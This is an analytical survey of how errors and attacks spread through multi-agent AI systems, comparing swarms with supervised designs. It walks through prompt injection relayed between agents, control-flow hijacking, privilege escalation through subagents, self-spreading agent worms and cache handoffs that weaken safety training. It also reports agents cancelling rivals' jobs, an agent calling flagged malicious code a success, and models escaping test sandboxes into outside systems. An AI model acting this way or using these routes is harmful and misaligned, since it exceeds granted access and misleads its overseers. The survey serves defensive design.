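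If the supervisor is compromised, the reach returns to the full 20. If a quarter of all faults began in the supervisor and the rest in the orders agent, the expected reach would rise from 7.2 to 10.4. If three-eighths began in the supervisor, it would be 12, matching the average for the one-way pipeline, which has no inspector. A supervisor may also be more exposed than any one worker, since it reads what all of them write.

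The count understates the problem because it is 20 whether a supervisor overlooks a fault or is itself compromised. A supervisor that overlooks a fault passes on one bad message, while a compromised supervisor can keep sending new instructions, choose which agent receives each one, and withhold any report that might reveal what is happening.

### Reach is a ceiling on damage

These figures are upper limits on how far a fault can spread, and they don't predict how much damage it will do. Parisel gives the same caveat about effective autonomy, which by design counts every action that every reachable agent can take, whether or not a fault would use it.

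Kanchi's main experiment shows how much agents' behavior can vary when the harm they are able to do stays the same. Two agents running on the same model each had to finish a software release before a deadline, and each had permission to cancel the other's jobs. Kanchi kept the permissions and tasks the same and varied three things: whether the agents competed for reward, whether the prompt listed interference as an available action, and whether it stated what the agent would gain. When the prompt didn't list interference, none of the three models interfered in any of the 52 episodes per condition, although the tool was always available. When all three factors were present, the models interfered in 18, 48 and 52 of 52 episodes. Two newer models given the same opportunity did not interfere in any of their 100 episodes.

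So the same permissions never, sometimes or always led to interference, depending on the setting. A developer who tested only the first setting would have thought the permissions were harmless.

*SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), adds a theoretical reason to design for the ceiling. It proves that no general procedure can decide in advance, for every possible agent and input, whether the agent will try to exceed a fixed set of permissions. The proof constructs an agent that misbehaves only if an arbitrary computation eventually finishes, and no program can determine that in every case. The theorem concerns all possible agents, so tests of a particular one can still be useful. But tests cover only the inputs that someone thought to try, whereas an agent that lacks a tool can't use it on any input.

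Counting actions can also misstate the possible damage, because it gives a delivery look-up the same weight as a refund and counts each kind of action once, however often the agent repeats it. If the payment tool has no limit, a fault that reaches that one action can empty the shop's account.

Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, propose nested limits for this reason, with restrictions on file and network access inside caps on call rate and spending. If the shop's payment tool blocked refunds above $100 and stopped after 20 a day, a fault could cost at most $2,000 a day in refunds, however many agents it had misled. However, a customer with a legitimate $150 claim would have to wait for a person to handle it.

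### When the word fits

In a closed swarm, where the agents and their permissions are fixed, the combined authority of all the agents limits what a fault can do. In the example, that limit is 20 actions. "Unbounded" is therefore too strong, but the critics are right that the swarm's structure adds no tighter bound. The maximum blast radius may be the same for a fault in the least important agent as for one in the most powerful. Other designs do set a tighter bound. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proves that, under its rules for narrowing permissions, the blast radius cannot grow along a chain of delegation.

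The blast radius becomes unbounded when the list of agents or permissions can grow during the run, for example when agents create other agents. New agents that receive only tools the swarm already has don't widen the blast radius, though more copies can do more harm per minute. The risk is much greater if an agent can give new agents tools that no existing agent holds.

Agents may also gain credentials. Kanchi describes a case at Cline, a coding tool with millions of users, where an agent only sorted reported issues but shared broad credentials with the system that publishes new versions. Attackers compromised the agent through prompt injection, and an unauthorized package went out to the public. A diagram of assigned tasks would have shown little of this risk.

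Finally, agents may reach systems outside the swarm. In July 2026, according to Kanchi, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models in cybersecurity evaluations had compromised three outside organizations while wrongly believing that everything they could access was part of the exercise. OpenAI reported in the same month that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kanchi points out that in all three incidents the agents used access that they technically had but that nobody meant them to use. A correct ceiling on the blast radius would therefore have had to cover every system the agents could connect to, including those the developers never intended them to use.

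Wibowo and Polyzos apply the phrase "unbounded blast radius" to closed systems, which a single developer builds and controls. The phrase fits better for the open networks they discuss separately, where agents from different developers find one another at runtime. No one has a complete list of the agents in such a network, so no one can work out everything they are collectively authorized to do.

The shop is closer to the closed case, except that its email agent can write to any customer. A customer who receives a convincing message from the shop may follow a link or send card details to a stranger. The count of 20 includes sending that email but not what the customer does next.

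## Do ordinary errors spread further without a hierarchy?

Ordinary errors, those nobody planted, don't reliably spread further in systems without a supervisor. They spread when no other agent checks the faulty work, or when the next agent has only one source for the facts it needs. A supervisor can check the work, but it can also become the only source. Three large experiments produced different results on hierarchy, mostly because they covered different kinds of failure, and none of them tested handoffs. The one direct comparison of a swarm with a supervisor slightly favored the swarm.

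### When one agent is wrong

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, took six existing multi-agent systems and made one agent in each faulty. Two systems were linear, with work passing one way down a chain. Two were flat, with all communication running in both directions. The other two were hierarchical, with one agent above others that also talked among themselves.

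The researchers created faults in two ways. One method rewrote an agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes while appearing to do its job. The other altered the agent's messages after it wrote them, corrupting a fifth of the lines or sentences in each. The other agents had no warning. The agents wrote short programs, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated ambiguous sentences and judged which of two answers was better. The results below are averages across both methods and two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

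| Structure | Score without faults | Score with one faulty agent | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 60.4 | 54.9 | 5.5 |
| Flat | 60.9 | 50.4 | 10.5 |
| Linear | 61.4 | 37.7 | 23.7 |

The paper's abstract gives the drops as percentages, but they are points on a scale from 0 to 100. In relative terms, the hierarchical systems lost about 9% of their score, the flat ones 17% and the linear ones 39%.

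Part of the hierarchical advantage came from having a second opinion. One of the two hierarchical systems had two debaters and a judge, and the faulty agent was one of the debaters, so the judge always had another answer to compare. In the linear systems, only the faulty agent wrote the code. Huang and colleagues attribute the result to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of the same answer. A supervisor in the shop would usually get a single report from one orders agent and have nothing to compare it to.

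The main experiment also placed the fault only in an agent that did the work, not in one that assigned it. In further tests, faults in the assigning agents did more harm. A five-agent software team scored 26.8 on programming with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. In another system, corrupting the solver's messages lowered the arithmetic score from 28 to 20. Corrupting both the solver's and the critic's messages lowered it to 14, and corrupting both the solver's and the planner's lowered it to 12. A hierarchy therefore offers some protection against mistakes by its workers but is still vulnerable to mistakes by its leader.

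The results for the flat systems are weak evidence about a swarm of five specialists. One system was a conversation between two agents, and the other was a single model playing two to five characters. Only the two-agent system was tested on all four tasks, so it is the only flat system with results outside programming.

A smaller arithmetic test by Huang and colleagues addresses the question more directly. It compared four agents that all exchanged answers with one another against a leader with three workers. With a faulty agent, the leader's team fell from 36% correct to 30% or 28%, depending on the type of fault, while the team of equals fell from 28% to 20% or 16%. But the test had only 50 questions, so the leader's team lost three or four correct answers and the equals lost four or six, a difference too small to establish much.

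The hierarchical systems still did best when the researchers switched to Llama 3.1 70B, but the order of the flat and linear systems was less stable. With corrupted messages, the flat systems lost 40.2 points and the linear ones lost 35.1.

### Checking without a supervisor

Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies. The Inspector is an additional agent that intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds. The Challenger changes the existing agents' instructions so that each may dispute what it receives.

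They tested both on a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester, which scored 76.2 on programming when nothing was wrong.

| Protection | Score with rewritten instructions | Score with corrupted messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Challenger | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| Inspector | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 75.0 | 73.8 |

The Challenger recovered 83% of the loss from rewritten instructions and 88% from corrupted messages. The Inspector recovered 95% and 76%, respectively, and the two together recovered 96% and 93%. The often-quoted 96.4% is therefore the best result for one system on one task.

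The Challenger is the more interesting of the two for a swarm because it needs no supervisor. Developers could add similar instructions to every agent in the shop. When no agent was faulty in the experiment, the Challenger lowered the score only slightly, from 76.2 to 74.6.

Code is unusually easy to check, though. A reader can see that a loop starts at the wrong number, but the refunds agent can't tell from a message whether a courier confirmed the damage. Even with code, the kind of error matters. The same three-agent team ran its programs through a compiler, and syntax errors barely affected its score (75.6), while errors of meaning cut it to 40.9. In one case study, agents accepted code with a bug they would otherwise have found, because a comment described the bug as fixed, and an agent that disputes only what looks suspicious will miss errors like that.

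### What "error amplification" measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made no agent faulty on purpose. They ran 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark, and compared single agents with four kinds of team that had the same tools, prompts and computing budget:

- Centralized teams had an orchestrator that assigned work to the others and reviewed it.
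- Decentralized teams held rounds of debate in which every agent could address every other.
- Hybrid teams had an orchestrator and some direct exchange between peers.
- Independent agents worked alone, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them.

| Architecture | Trace-level error amplification | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Centralized | 4.4 | 46.3% |
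| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% |
| Decentralized | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% |

Kim and colleagues define trace-level amplification as the extra work that coordination failures cause, and estimate it from the text of each run's logs. It doesn't measure how far errors spread. Independent agents have the highest amplification figure, but they never exchange messages, so an error cannot pass from one to another. The metric may be useful for predicting cost, but a figure of 7.8 for a decentralized team doesn't mean that the team makes 7.8 times as many mistakes in its final answers.

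Their task-level measure, a team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, is a more direct test of that question, and it is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Based on the average success rates in the table, decentralized teams failed slightly less often than centralized ones, at 52.3% against 53.7%.

Trace-level amplification also did not significantly predict performance in Kim and colleagues' regression (p = 0.658), which controlled for other features of the teams, such as efficiency and overhead. Amplification interacted with how well a single agent performed on the task, but that effect was no longer significant after a correction for testing many effects at once. The regression can't rule out amplification as a cause, because it used one amplification value per architecture across all benchmarks. This makes the effect of amplification hard to separate from that of other differences between the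 architectures.

The breakdown of errors by type gives some support to centralized review. Agents left out facts they had already established in 8.3% of cases under an orchestrator and 11.2% in decentralized teams. Contradictions occurred in 9.1% and 11.5% of cases, and coordination failures in 1.8% and 3.2%. Accumulated calculation errors were equally common in both, at 18.3%. Hybrid teams had the most coordination failures, at 12.4%, so adding peer communication to a hierarchy can make coordination worse.

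Decentralized teams did best on two of the six benchmarks. In web research, they succeeded 34.7% of the time, compared with 31.8% for a single agent, while centralized teams barely improved on the single agent. On Workbench, a set of office tasks with 16 tools, decentralized teams succeeded 66.4% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the single agent and 62.1% for centralized teams. Workbench is the benchmark closest to the shop's work.

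Centralized teams did slightly better than decentralized ones in financial analysis (63.1% against 60.9%) and in software repair (50.6% against 49.4%). On PlanCraft, a benchmark of crafting problems from the game Minecraft, every type of team did worse than a single agent. One agent can look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the item in three quick steps, but the centralized teams used much of their budget dividing these steps between several agents.

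The PlanCraft ranking has changed with newer models. In *AutoSwarm*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) adapted the same architectures and ran them with a 2026 model on 117 of the crafting problems. Independent agents solved 70.09% and a single agent solved 60.68%. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, independent agents had come last with 17.0%, compared with 56.8% for the single agent. Review still helped in Li and colleagues' own framework, where supervisors check results before other agents may use them. Removing it lowered the success rate by 12.82 percentage points, or 15 problems.

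### When a message is damaged

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested sound agents but interfered with the messages between them by dropping some, delaying others past a deadline, replaying old ones, removing part of the content or altering its meaning. The study covered more than 29,000 runs with three models on 100 tasks, including online shopping, website administration and software repair.

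Zhou and colleagues compared three workflows. In the sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision. The flat workflow adds a direct line to this chain from the worker to the final agent. In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor gives the worker its task, receives the evidence and makes the decision itself. When messages were damaged, the flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%.

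Nearly all of that advantage came from the direct line, which carried an undamaged copy of the worker's evidence. When the researchers removed the evidence message to the verifier, the flat workflow's success rate was 66.5 points higher than the sequential one's. When they altered the message's meaning, it was 42.3 points higher. For faults in earlier messages, the gap was less than 0.7 points. If the worker never receives its request, for example, it produces no evidence for the direct line to carry.

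The result is therefore stronger evidence for the benefit of spare copies than for the benefit of having no supervisor. A supervisor with a second, undamaged line to the worker would presumably have done well too.

The success rates near 3% also reflect a severe test, and an occasional lost message would not ruin 97% of a shop's cases. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment hit the evidence message, which is the message that the direct line duplicated. Some tasks also required the right evidence as well as the right answer. In one run on a discussion forum, the system gave the correct answer but failed because three required pieces of evidence were missing.

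A workflow without a backup line of communication can sometimes recover lost information by looking it up again. On the website administration tasks, the worker went through pages in a loop, so it could often retrieve a lost observation later. In 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with one of the models, the worker obtained a later table of results 82 times, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs in which it did not obtain a later table all failed.

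### Failures that nobody notices

A missing message is often easier to handle than an incomplete one. Zhou and colleagues had full detection records for 8,335 failed runs, and in 20.7% of them the work continued with no immediate sign of trouble. This happened in 76.2% of the runs where part of a message was missing and 26.3% of those where its meaning had changed. It never happened when the evidence message did not arrive, because the next agent was waiting for it.

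In the shop, a refunds agent without an order record will probably stop or ask for one. But if the record arrives without the note that the courier hasn't confirmed the damage, the agent may just pay the refund.

The spare line did little to prevent silent failures. In the runs with full records, it cut the overall failure rate from 94.6% in the sequential workflow to 32.1% in the flat one, but silent failures fell only from 17.6% of runs to 16.6%. Most of the failures it eliminated were ones a developer would have noticed anyway, and silent failures made up more than half of the failures that remained.

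Zhou and colleagues tested separate remedies for lost messages and bad content. One resent missing requests and blocked duplicates. The other checked whether the evidence was complete and consistent, and fetched it again if it wasn't. Of 106 failures in unprotected runs, the first remedy fixed 67.9% and the second fixed the other 32.1%, with no overlap.

The new evidence must come from an undamaged source, because forwarding another copy of a corrupted message repeats the error. In one test of the sequential workflow, all 18 runs failed without protection. With both remedies, all 18 succeeded when the fault affected only the original message, but none succeeded when it also affected the replacements. The flat workflow completed all 18 runs in both cases and failed only when the fault also reached its direct line.

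### Why the verdicts differ

The three studies use "flat" or "decentralized" for quite different systems, and they test different failures.

| Study | What went wrong | The design without a hierarchy | What limited the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | One agent's work | Two-way conversation, sometimes between only two agents | An agent that could compare or dispute answers |
| Kim and colleagues | Models' ordinary mistakes | Debate among all the agents | Review by an orchestrator or by peers |
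| Zhou and colleagues | A message between sound agents | A chain with one additional direct line | An intact copy of the evidence |

A checkpoint helps when an agent is wrong, provided the checker has something to compare the answer with. It helps much less when a message goes missing, since the checker may be the one that never receives it. A spare path can replace a lost message, but if the sender was wrong, both paths deliver the same mistake.

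Suppose the shop's orders agent misreads the kettle's price and writes that it cost $400 instead of $40. Sending that message twice won't help the refunds agent catch the error. It needs the order record and an instruction to compare the message with it. OpenAI's default handoff passes on tool results, so the refunds agent would have the record. Under Microsoft's default, it would have the record only if it could look up the order itself. This difference could matter more than whether the shop has a supervisor, although none of the three studies tested it.

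### Swarm against supervisor

In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Architectures*, Fu-Hinthorn (2025) compared the two designs directly for LangChain, which publishes software for both. The test ran GPT-4o on 100 customer service tasks from a retail benchmark. To make the systems harder to manage, Fu-Hinthorn added up to six unrelated areas of work, such as a pharmacy and a restaurant, each with 19 tools and its own instructions.

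The swarm did slightly better than the supervisor throughout and used less text. The supervisor's main weakness was that it sometimes misstated the specialists' findings, which it had to paraphrase because only it could write to the customer. In the swarm, the active specialist replied directly. LangChain let the supervisor forward a specialist's answer word for word and removed its routing messages from what the specialists read. These and other changes raised the supervisor's performance by nearly 50%, but it still trailed the swarm.

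These tasks are close to the shop's, but each needed only one specialist, so the swarm had little chance to pass an error down a chain. Fu-Hinthorn also didn't introduce any faults. The comparison shows that a supervisor can add errors of its own, but not which design contains errors better.

*AppSci-Bench* (2026) gives a more recent example of a supervisor losing information. An orchestrator asked a coding agent for a program to review contracts but left out the name of the field that held the file. The coding agent guessed three other names, and the finished program never received the contract. The benchmark contrasts this with a single agent that reads the task's specification and writes the code itself, so no intermediary can omit the name.

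### What a handoff does to an earlier mistake

In a swarm, no supervisor paraphrases messages between agents, but the next agent may inherit a conversation full of earlier agents' mistakes. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Handoff Tax* by switching models partway through software repair tasks. They ran 58,000 trials, using a cheaper and a stronger model from each of the Claude and GPT families.

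When the stronger model took over with the full history, it closed less than half of the quality gap between the two models. It did better with only the edited files and no conversation.

| Takeover | Claude, full history | Claude, files only | GPT, full history | GPT, files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model takes over | 47% | 64% | 36% | 84% |
| Cheaper model takes over | 50% | 28% | 79% | 53% |

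The percentages show how much of the stronger model's advantage over the cheaper one remained in the final result. The history helped the cheaper model because it contained the stronger model's reasoning. Removing the conversation from a handoff therefore removes good influence as well as bad.

With the Claude models, the stronger model solved 79.2% of the tasks when it started from scratch and 69.2% when it continued from the full history. Starting again also cost less, an average of $0.90 including the abandoned work, compared with $1.61. When a case goes wrong in a swarm, handing the whole conversation to a more capable agent may therefore be a mistake.

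Unlike the experiment, which changed the model but kept the job the same, the shop's handoffs change the job. The refunds agent doesn't continue the orders agent's search, so it may be less likely to persist with a wrong approach. It still needs the facts the search found, but a short record of them may work better than the full conversation, as long as the record includes every condition on payment.

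This requirement is hard to meet, and Sun and colleagues measured how often it fails. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of the handoff records no longer treated an unmet requirement as a reason to stop, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 31.9% of cases. When the record left the matter for someone else to resolve, 76.7% lost that instruction, and the next agent took the forbidden action in 60.8% of cases. Because the second kind of record lost its constraint less often but led to the forbidden action about twice as often, counting lost constraints is not enough to estimate the harm.

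In one set of damaged records, agents took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time, and restoring the full description of the requirement reduced this to zero. In a related test, restoring only the label that marked the requirement as a reason to stop was enough. The shop could do something similar without a supervisor by giving each handoff a fixed field for conditions that block payment and having the program copy that field unchanged.

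### Coding agents as equals

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, let agents organize themselves. The agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, where each claimed a task and updated its progress. Locks were supposed to stop two agents from taking the same task.

Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the pace of two or three. Cursor then replaced the locks with a simpler rule that rejected an agent's update if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This worked more reliably, but the agents still avoided hard problems and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole project. The main problem was a lack of progress, and there was little sign that one agent's mistakes spread to the others.

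Cursor switched to planners that create tasks, workers that carry them out, and a judge that decides after each cycle whether to continue. According to Lin, this solved most of the coordination problems and let hundreds of workers share a project. The account gives no error rates for either arrangement. It also conflicts to some extent with Microsoft's experience with Agensh, where up to 1,024 workers coordinated as equals. Cursor's difficulties may have come as much from its models, prompts and shared file as from the lack of a hierarchy.

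Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent responsible for quality control and resolving conflicts between workers' changes. The company dropped it because it caused more bottlenecks than it removed and the workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. Cursor's system still assigns work through a hierarchy, but no single agent has to handle every change.

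## How does an attack pass from one agent to the next?

An attack spreads when one agent reads planted text and passes it on in a form that the next agent treats as legitimate. The attacker may control only a web page, a file or a chat message. Several of the most effective attacks work through a supervisor, so their success rates don't apply directly to a swarm, but peers can also pass attacks to each other.

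### How planted text becomes a colleague's request

In the shop, the planted line about a $900 refund passes from the triage agent to the orders agent to the refunds agent. If the program passes on the whole conversation, the line arrives as part of the customer's message. The refunds agent may still treat it as true, but its input shows that the claim came with the request for money.

The danger grows if the orders agent summarizes the case in its own words and writes that the shop has approved a $900 refund. The untrusted claim then looks like a request from one of the shop's own agents, with no sign of where it came from. An attacker doesn't have to break into the orders agent for this to happen, because summarizing the case is part of its job.

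When the refunds agent pays, it becomes a confused deputy, because it uses its authority for someone who has no power to approve refunds. Ordinary permission checks don't catch this, because the shop allows each agent's action. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) calls such attacks "emergent" because the harm comes from a combination of authorized actions.

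To stop the payment, a defender needs to know who first claimed that the shop had approved the refund, whether that person was allowed to approve it, and what the agent reading the claim can do. The defender can't learn any of this from the name of the last agent to repeat the claim.

A similar attack worked on a commercial product, ServiceNow's business software, whose Now Assist agents can discover one another and recruit help. AppOmni, a security company, got a harmless-looking agent to recruit more powerful ones, which changed some records and emailed the contents of others to an outside address, even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on. The Hacker News (2025) quotes AppOmni's Aaron Costello as saying that this "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behavior under certain default settings.

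Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether models trust other agents more than they trust users or documents. Of 18 models given the same harmful command, 17 ran it when it came from a user, 15 when it came from a document, and all 18 when it came from another agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, refused the command in the document but obeyed the agent.

These counts are a poor guide to how often an attack would work, because Lupinacci and colleagues called a model vulnerable if one of up to 18 attempts succeeded. Also, the only job of the agent that ran the command was to carry out what the other agent sent. It may have complied because of that job as much as because of any special trust in other agents.

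### Misdirected control flow

Agents exchange the content of their work and reports on its progress, such as an error message or a note that a step is complete. An attacker who can imitate a progress report can influence which agent acts next. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, call this control-flow hijacking. In such an attack, one agent reads a malicious page and reports what looks like an ordinary problem. The supervisor then looks for a way around it, as its developers intended, and sends the job to an agent that can run code.

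Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on three frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT) with four models from 2024. The attacker controlled only a web page or file that the user asked the system to open. The attack succeeded if the system ran code that would have given the attacker remote control of the computer.

The paper reports average success rates of 45% to 64% for the web page, depending on the configuration, but the three AutoGen averages in that range seem to belong to an attack that used a malicious local file. They match the model-by-model results for that attack, while those for the web page average 67% to 77%. A screenshot of the page also worked in roughly a third of AutoGen runs, so a filter that scans only text would miss some attacks.

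Well-known forms of prompt injection succeeded in at most 1% of runs on these systems. GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when a user asked for it directly, but systems built on GPT-4o ran it in 58% to 90% of the web page tests. A model's refusals in chat are therefore poor evidence of how a team of agents built on it will behave.

One agent's caution did not reliably protect the others. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and wrote a warning beside it, but told the supervisor it had succeeded. The supervisor then ordered it to run the code.

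One AutoGen configuration had no supervisor, and its agents took turns in a fixed order. The web page attack had its highest average success rate, 77%, against this configuration. Removing the supervisor gave no protection in this case, but the configuration wasn't a swarm, because its agents couldn't choose who acted next.

### Text that gains rank

Developers train models to give text different weight depending on its source. The system's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's messages. Tool results, such as the contents of a file, rank lowest, and the model is normally not supposed to follow instructions in them. The program that runs the agent labels each piece of text with its source, and the model relies on those labels.

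When a main agent delegates a task, the program starts a new conversation for the subagent and enters the task there as a user's message. If the task came from a file planted by an attacker, the subagent receives text of the lowest rank as a user's request. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this instruction privilege escalation. The program causes the error by applying the wrong label, which the subagent reads correctly.

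He and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a server program that openly let outsiders run commands on the computer. When the coding tool Codex, running GPT-5.5, read a file containing an instruction to start the server, it inspected the program and refused. But when the main agent delegated the task to a subagent running the same model, the subagent started the server. Codex can also have a separate model review risky actions. The reviewer rated this one high risk but allowed it because "the user explicitly approved this exact action". The approval had actually come from the main agent, which was following the planted file.

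The full experiment covered 13 harmful goals, such as stealing credentials or deleting a database, on six coding tools. The attacker controlled only files in the agent's project. As a baseline, He and colleagues left the instructions in a file and tried three known injection methods, with up to 10 attempts each. These methods succeeded on nine of the 78 combinations of tool and goal. The attack through a subagent succeeded on all 78, also with up to 10 attempts each.

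| Coding tool and model | Goals achieved from a file, of 13 | Success per attempt through a subagent | The same, with automatic review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 0 | 31.7% | 37.1% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 61.7% | No such mode |
| Qwen Code, Qwen3.7 Max | 1 | 61.7% | 59.1% |
| Kimi, Kimi 3 | 0 | 64.9% | No such mode |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1 | 72.5% | No such mode |

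These results come from supervised systems, in which a main agent directs subagents. A handoff that passes on the original conversation could keep the original labels, so the refunds agent would still see an order record as the result of a tool call. A handoff that passes only a note from the previous agent, as in the TypeScript version of Strands, may lose the labels. He et al. didn't test this, but they found the same weakness when no subagent was involved. When an agent stored a goal or scheduled a task for later, the program returned the text as a user's message, and the attack again achieved all 13 goals in each of the four cases they tried.

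### Instructions that copy themselves

An attack can also include an instruction to pass it on, so that each agent that obeys becomes a new source of the attack. In 2024, the studies Agent Smith and Prompt Infection tested this. Agent Smith spread a doctored image through a simulated population of agents, and Prompt Infection spread text in a similar way. According to Triedman and colleagues, Prompt Infection led GPT-4o agents to take harmful actions more than 80% of the time.

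*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) studies agents that run for long periods, keep notes in files and reread those files on a schedule. An agent reads a message containing the attack, saves part of it in its notes and rereads it at the next scheduled check. It then posts the text to a shared channel, where other agents read it and may do the same. The attacker's only action was to send one message from an account with no special privileges.

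The attack worked on all three frameworks that Zha and Wang tested. It passed along chains of three agents, including one chain that crossed between frameworks. In another test, an agent that could only use files and send messages passed the attack to one that could run programs, and the second agent carried out the attacker's instructions with its own, broader permissions. Zha and Wang report that the attack always worked on the two models they compared, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both are small, older models.

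*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a more useful estimate from a larger experiment. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials with five models on OpenClaw, an open-source platform for personal agents. Infected agents spread it by sharing a link, recommending an add-on or sending the instructions directly. Recommending an add-on worked best, with an 82% success rate. The attacker needed to be able to post in the agents' channels, publish an add-on in a public marketplace and control a web page. The attack survived up to five transfers from agent to agent, although it weakened as models reworded the text.

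The agents in both studies are peers, but they don't hand over control of a task. Each agent keeps its own tools and work, and only influences the others.

### Supervisors and peers as targets

For security, the position of a compromised agent matters more than how well the design performs, which is what *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* and similar experiments compare. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes tests with one malicious agent in a group of six. When every agent could message every other, the attacker succeeded 33% of the time. In a star, where all messages pass through one agent at the center, it succeeded 65% of the time from the center and 24% from the edge.

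If the attacker is equally likely to hold any of the six positions, the star averages about 31%, nearly the same as the fully connected group. A supervisor in such a system has less effect on the average risk than on which agent is worth attacking. The attacker in these tests controlled an entire agent, which is much harder than planting text.

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), the attacker controlled only material that the agents processed, such as documents and database records. In a six-agent system, injection through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Attacks that cascaded through the system succeeded 28% of the time and did the most damage when they worked.

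Peers don't always pass an attack on. *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) tested a group chat in which attempts to extract a secret mostly failed. One agent did reveal it, but the other two did not repeat it. The paper also tested a system in which a root agent coordinated the others. A prompt that failed there in all five trials succeeded in three of five when the attacker repeated it up to 15 times, so a low success rate per attempt offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying.

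Handoff systems have received less attention. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) includes them in a benchmark of 300 attacks, alongside supervised teams and agents that take turns in a fixed order. It concludes that multi-agent systems in general are highly vulnerable. Its prompt injection tests give the agents an extra, malicious tool and check whether the attack gets an agent to use it. These tests measure the attacker's influence, but a real refunds agent would have only the tools that the shop gave it.

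### What newer models and stricter settings change

The studies used different attacks, so their success rates don't show whether newer models are more resistant than older ones. But baseline tests by He and colleagues suggest that several 2026 models are good at ignoring harmful instructions in a file. This resistance depends heavily on the instructions appearing as file content, and much of it disappears when they reach a subagent as a user request.

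Models don't always obey higher-ranked instructions more, though. He et al. also planted instructions in a new subagent's permanent configuration, which ranks above the user's messages. When the instructions openly stated their harmful purpose, Claude Code refused all 13 goals, while the other tools achieved between seven and 13. Zha and Wang likewise found that models complied with planted text more often when it appeared in the user's message than in the system instructions. They suggest that models treat a user's message as a command to carry out now, and system instructions more as background.

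Across the three tools that offer automatic review, it reduced the number of goals achieved through openly harmful configurations from 18 of 39 to 9. When the configuration instead pointed to a separate file containing the harmful code, the attack achieved every goal on every tool, with or without review. Review also made almost no difference to delegated tasks, because they appeared to have the user's approval.

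Limiting what agents can do had a clearer effect in Zha and Wang's tests. An infected agent that couldn't send messages stayed infected but couldn't spread the attack, while one that couldn't write files could spread the attack but didn't retain it. Removing both permissions prevented the attack from spreading or persisting, but also stopped the agent from doing its normal work. The shop faces the same difficulty, since a refunds agent without a payment tool is safe but can't issue refunds.

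Zhang and colleagues found a defense with fewer drawbacks. Running agents in OpenClaw's sandbox, an isolated environment that limits their access to the rest of the computer, stopped the attack completely. However, none of the public configurations they examined enabled the controls needed to break the cycle of infection.

### Handoffs that pass internal state instead of text

When a model reads text, it computes a large set of intermediate values, called a key-value (KV) cache, and uses them to write its answer. In an ordinary handoff, the next agent's model has to read the conversation and compute its own cache. To save time, researchers have begun to pass the cache itself to the next agent. If the two agents use different models, a component called a mapper translates the cache into the second model's format. The second model then answers from text it never read, and there is no message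 between the agents for a filter to check.

*Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested how passing a cache between models affects safety. The main injection test used a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to ignore instructions in untrusted material. When this model read the material itself, it followed 0.4% of the planted instructions. When a smaller model without that training read the material and passed its cache to the Llama model, the rate rose to 26–30% with the four mappers in their default form. With one mapper trained on chat conversations, it reached 44.2%.

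The ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B, without the special training, followed 34.7% of the planted instructions when it read the material itself. The handoff therefore removed most of the protection. Translation errors were not the main reason, because the rate was still 31.9% when Baser and colleagues had the ordinary version read the material and pass its cache directly to the protected one, with no mapper between them. The training seems to work mainly while a model is reading, so it helps little when another model does the reading.

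Refusals of harmful requests weakened too. Baser and colleagues tested 24 combinations of models and mappers, using three families of openly available models. Even without an attacker, the receiving model complied with significantly more harmful requests in 13 of the 24, by up to 24.6 percentage points. With Llama models, however, four of the eight mappers made the receiving model comply less often. When an attacker could replace the first model with a version stripped of its safety training, compliance rose in all 24 combinations, by 16.3 to 45.4 points.

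The experiments covered delegation, where a subagent returns its cache to the main agent, and cascades, where one model passes a request to another to answer. A cascade more closely resembles a swarm because the first model doesn't get control back. The injection tests used delegation, but the weakness they exposed would apply to any agent that relies on a less protected peer to read for it.

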